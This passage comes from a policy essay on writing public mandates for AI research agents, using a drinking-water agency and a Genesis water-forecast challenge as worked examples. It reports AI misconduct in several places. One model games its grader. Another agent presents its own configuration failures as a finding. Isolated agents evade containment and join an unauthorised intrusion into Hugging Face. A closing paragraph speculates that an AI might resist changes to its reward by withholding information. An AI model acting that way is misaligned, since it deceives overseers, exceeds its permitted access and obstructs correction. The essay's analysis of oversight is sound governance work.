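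Legislatures have the authority to question an agent's interpretation of its objective, but they are unlikely to discover that interpretation without help. Australian ministers seldom read the attachments to a proposal that affected hundreds of thousands of people, so few politicians will study the reward for an agent that tests filters. They may act if an auditor or journalist tells them in plain words that the tests left out phosphate. They may still be slow. Congress took about ten months to close the office behind Total Information Awareness, whereas an agent could finish its search in days.

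Courts are the most limited of the three. Judges could rule against Robodebt because the law specified how to calculate a person's income, but no law specifies what a research agent should put in its test water. Courts can still step in when a choice breaks some other rule, as Judge Mehta did over the energy grants. People injured by an experiment, such as a family poisoned by a filter, could also sue. But a family whose wells the agent never considered would usually have no legal claim.

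## What a mandate for research agents should fix and what it should leave open

The families with phosphate in their wells would have a stronger complaint if the water agency had promised in writing, before the work began, that its filters would clean their water too. But officials cannot put everything in writing, because an AI research agent makes thousands of small choices, and officials would have to do the research themselves to settle them all beforehand.

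### Why no mandate can be complete

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. Someone who orders 100 pounds of peas for next Tuesday does not expect to pay for rotten ones, and the seller does not expect to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, even if the contract mentions neither case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, each extra condition takes work to write, and some things people value are too hard to measure or reward. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

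They illustrate this with a robot that has learned to move boxes across an empty room. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, the robot will knock over a vase that is later placed in its path. A person with the same written instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill the gaps in her contract and she knows she could lose pay, her job or her reputation for breaking it.

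Current language models have absorbed much of this common sense, so an agent told to move boxes would probably spare the vase. But an agent can understand what people want and still do something else, as the late version of o3 did when it believed its grader rewarded finishing by any means. Common sense is also not enough when people disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, so nobody cares about the vase. Then they imagine that the vase is sacred to those patients. The agent cannot look up the right answer to such a dispute, so somebody needs the authority to settle it.

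When a contract leaves a gap, economists' standard rule is to give the decision to the party whose unwritten choices add more to the value of the joint work. The rule is designed to maximise the joint profit of the parties to the contract, and the people a public project serves, such as the families who will drink the water in a drinking-water project, are not parties to it. If public agencies followed this rule, they would hand over more decisions to research agents as the agents improved, including decisions about whom the work should help.

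People often deliberately leave a term open when they expect to learn more, then renegotiate it later. The water agency could likewise leave the type of filter open, as long as its mandate names the person who will choose it.

### Three levels of rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules. Constitutional rules determine who may decide, collective-choice rules govern what those people decide together, and operational rules govern the daily work. Törnberg draws on this distinction in his proposal for dividing authority between people and agents. The table applies the three levels to the water agency.

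| Level | What it settles | In the water example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | Who may decide, and who can remove them | Which agency is responsible for drinking water, and which minister answers for it | The legislature |
| Collective choice | What the work is for, and which risks are acceptable | Whose wells count, how safe the water must be, what agents may never do | Agency officials, after consulting the people affected |
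| Operational | How the work gets done | Which materials to simulate, in what order, with which software | Agents and the researchers who supervise them |

Some choices, like the choice of test water, only look operational. Officials can catch many of them by asking whether a different choice would change who benefits or who bears a risk. If it would, the decision belongs at the collective-choice level. By contrast, the order in which an agent simulates a thousand materials rarely matters to anyone outside the laboratory. An agent could ask the same question and flag the choices that affect people, but it would miss some, so officials should also check a sample of its records.

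Officials who move every decision up a level to be safe could get worse work from their subordinates. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. In this model, a subordinate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule them has less reason to find things out, so the boss may get better work by staying partly uninformed.

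The research teams who run AI agents might respond this way, though it is unclear whether the agents themselves do. This creates a conflict with accountability, because a parliament or auditor needs information to judge a choice. An agency could keep complete records and examine them at fixed reviews instead of interrupting every experiment.

### What agents can already decide

The case for delegating operational choices rests partly on *TasteVal*, which tested judgement separately from programming. The model under test chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. *TasteVal* set eight AI research tasks and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best human attempts, with a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

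Every task came with a problem already chosen and a clear score. When the researchers hid the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its results.

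The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a pump failed, an agent in the water laboratory might likewise report that the material it was testing does not capture arsenic.

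Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round, none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. Inventing methods is even harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to match a recent training technique that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

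For now, this evidence supports letting agents choose and run experiments while people check which results matter. The evidence comes mostly from AI research, where experiments are quick and easy to score, so agents may do worse on problems involving wells and rivers. But the efficiency of the leading models on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A mandate should therefore let officials hand more operational choices to agents after a new test, without rewriting its goals.

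### Screening 959 proposals

An agency could also use AI to decide which research proposals its experts read. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley et al., 2026) tested this on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had passed 323 of them on to expert review, and the study compared its decisions with those of two automated methods. One searched for keywords that people had chosen to reflect the programme's priorities, and the other asked a language model whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

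| Error | Keyword search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a proposal the committee wanted (of 323) | 68 (21%) | 175 (54%) |
| Kept a proposal the committee rejected (of 636) | 115 (18%) | 96 (15%) |

Wrong rejections matter more, because experts can still turn down a weak proposal but will never see one that the software has discarded.

The study is weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model they used. They also added rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, and those rules may have caused some of the wrong rejections. A stronger model with looser instructions might do much better. The committee may also have made mistakes.

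Even so, the result shows why an agency should check what its software rejects. The language model rejected 715 proposals, and the committee had wanted about a quarter of them. If officials had read 50 of the rejections at random, they could have expected to find about 12 that the committee wanted, enough to warn them.

The Indian study and *TasteVal* both measured skill against a standard that people had supplied. Even a model that always agreed with the committee would have shown only that it could apply the committee's priorities, not that it was entitled to set them.

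### Steering many agents at once

A mandate may have to cover thousands of agents. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up tasks, much like the helpers around Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle. About 700 also joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to learn how the tests worked.

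#### Fixed goals and free methods

Törnberg's proposal to fund public goals and leave the methods to agents makes good use of agents' strengths, and it encourages variety if the agents differ. But agents can exploit a loosely worded goal or reach it by means nobody would have approved, as the July incident shows. The mandate therefore has to limit methods, and somebody the agents can't control has to enforce those limits.

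#### Payment after validated results

A public body could pay only when independent testers confirm progress, so it would not have to predict which team or method will succeed. Teams could still profit from the testers' errors. Suppose the water agency pays $100,000 for each material that passes a laboratory test, and the test wrongly passes 5% of useless materials. A team that submitted 200 useless materials at $2,000 each would spend $400,000 and could expect ten to pass, earning it $1 million.

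If the agency also required a second test with independent errors, the team could expect only half a pass on average, worth $50,000, and the scheme would lose money. A second test with the same phosphate-free water would offer much less protection. The agency could also charge for testing. Törnberg proposes something similar for scientific publishing, where an agent's operator would have to earn credits by reviewing other work before submitting more of their own. He warns that such systems can encourage superficial reviews and keep newcomers out.

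Payment by results also favours teams that can afford to wait for their money and problems that are quick to test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes testing ideas in stages, first on computers, then in small studies and finally at full scale. An agency could pay a little along the way and hold back most of the money until the last stage, because agents can exploit flaws in simulations.

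#### A public reserve of computing

An agency could reserve some of its computing for problems that companies have little reason to pay for, as King's virtual research councils would. The reserve would help researchers who have a neglected problem and no money for chips, but applicants could relabel ordinary work as neglected. One company could also pose as dozens of small teams by copying its agents. Törnberg wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for every agent, which would let the agency cap each operator's share.

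A useful reserve would also include laboratory time and fieldwork, because computing is the wrong resource for a problem that lacks measurements. Families with untested wells, for example, need someone to take samples.

The water agency could combine these approaches. It could set goals and limits for the whole programme and pay for filters by results, because outsiders can test them reliably. It could use the reserve for problems such as dry wells, where a team may work for years before it has anything to test.

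### Rewriting a Genesis challenge

"Predicting U.S. Water for Energy" is one of the Genesis Mission's original 26 challenges. The Department of Energy wants AI to help forecast water supplies weeks to years ahead. The work would cover cloud physics, the flow of water above and below ground, and the wider water cycle. The department says the forecasts should suit "decision-making needs" but does not specify whose decisions. Unlike the challenges on nuclear power and the grid, this one has no numerical target.

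The table compares the published challenge with a possible mandate. The figures and dates in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Element | Published challenge | Possible mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Mainly producers and users of energy, with a mention of the nation's health and security | Power plants, farms that irrigate, and households, including those with private wells |
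| Owner | No named official | One named official in the Office of Science, who answers to Congress for the results |
| Main metric | None | The share of serious water shortages forecast three months ahead, scored separately for each group |
| Limits | None | No more than one warning in four may be false; everyone receives forecasts at the same time; agents may not control dams or pumps |
| Who may revise it | The Energy Secretary, when he updates the whole list | The Energy Secretary, after hearing from all three groups and publishing his reasons |
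| Stopping rule | None | Stop if forecasts are no better than existing ones for any of the three groups after two years |
| Expiry date | None | 31 December 2030, unless the Secretary publicly renews it |

Without the limit on false warnings, an agent could predict every shortage by issuing a warning for every place, every month. Releasing forecasts to everyone at once would stop a power company from buying up water before farmers knew it would be scarce.

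#### What changes when farmers and households count

Suppose an agent develops two forecasting models. Model A concentrates on the large rivers that cool power plants. Model B is somewhat less accurate for those rivers but more accurate for groundwater and water for crops. Both stay within the limit on false warnings.

| Share of serious shortages forecast | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 90% | 80% |
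| Farms | 50% | 70% |
| Households with wells | 30% | 65% |
| Equal average of the three groups | 57% | 72% |

If the metric covers only energy, the agent should choose model A. If all three groups count equally, it should choose model B.

The mandate needs more than the groups' names, because the weights also affect which model wins. If power plants count for 80% of the score and the other groups for 10% each, model A wins again, by 80% to 77.5%. If farms and households split the remaining weight equally, model A wins whenever power plants count for more than about 73%. An official who weighted the score by the money at stake might therefore restore the original priority without meaning to. A minimum of 60% for every group would rule out model A whatever the weights.

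The wider mandate would also change which data the agent needs. The agent could improve forecasts for power plants by studying large rivers, which people already measure closely. To help households, it might need sensors in places where nobody has measured groundwater. That would be slower and more expensive, and it would conflict with Gil's preference for problems that already have plenty of data.

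The Department of Energy probably could not widen the mandate alone, because states and other federal agencies hold much of the authority over water for farms and homes. The White House or Congress would have to involve those states and agencies. This is a constitutional choice in Ostrom's sense, and better forecasting would not settle it.

Even a careful metric would need revision. If farmers respond to a warning by planting crops that need less water, the shortage may never happen, and a useful forecast would count as a false alarm. Testers could instead check forecasts against past years, which no new warning can change, but the AI model's training data may already include when those droughts came. The official in charge would probably need both kinds of test and would have to judge how to combine them.

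### Whether so much detail slows discovery

Writing this kind of mandate takes time, and a precise goal can narrow what agents look for. Törnberg warns that rewards tied to goals may lead agents to neglect unexpected discoveries. An agent scored on water forecasts might detect an anomaly in its cloud data but not pursue it because it does not improve the forecast. Polanyi made an earlier version of this argument when he wrote that nobody could have planned relativity for its uses.

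The models in *TasteVal* seemed to work much less efficiently when they could not see how researchers would score them, so a clear metric may speed up progress on whatever it measures. Originality is harder to judge, but an AI reviewer found no component new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments.

The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either. Everyone was trying to raise a score with limited computing power, which may have discouraged bold ideas. But the study had no comparison group working without a target score, so it cannot show whether the target was responsible.

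The mandate for water forecasts lets agents choose their methods, so it rules out fewer discoveries than you might expect from its length. The department could also leave perhaps 15% of the computing unscored, ask agents to record surprising results, and let the official in charge fund further study of them. Teams could start cleaning up river data before officials decide how much weight to give each group.

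Officials should decide early who benefits, because the first version of an agreement is hard to undo. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the original terms of a contract shape any later bargaining over it. Once power companies rely on model A, they will have a reason to resist switching to model B. A sufficiently capable AI system might also resist a change to its reward, for example by withholding information. The Secretary should therefore get some of the evidence about whether to revise the agents' mandate from other sources.

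The objection is strongest for basic research. Another Genesis challenge, "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", includes questions such as what dark matter is. Nobody can say who will benefit from the answer, and any score would probably reward the wrong thing. A mandate for that work may need only an owner, a budget, safety limits and a date for review. A mandate for water forecasts needs more, because choosing one model over another can leave a family without warning that its well is about to run dry.
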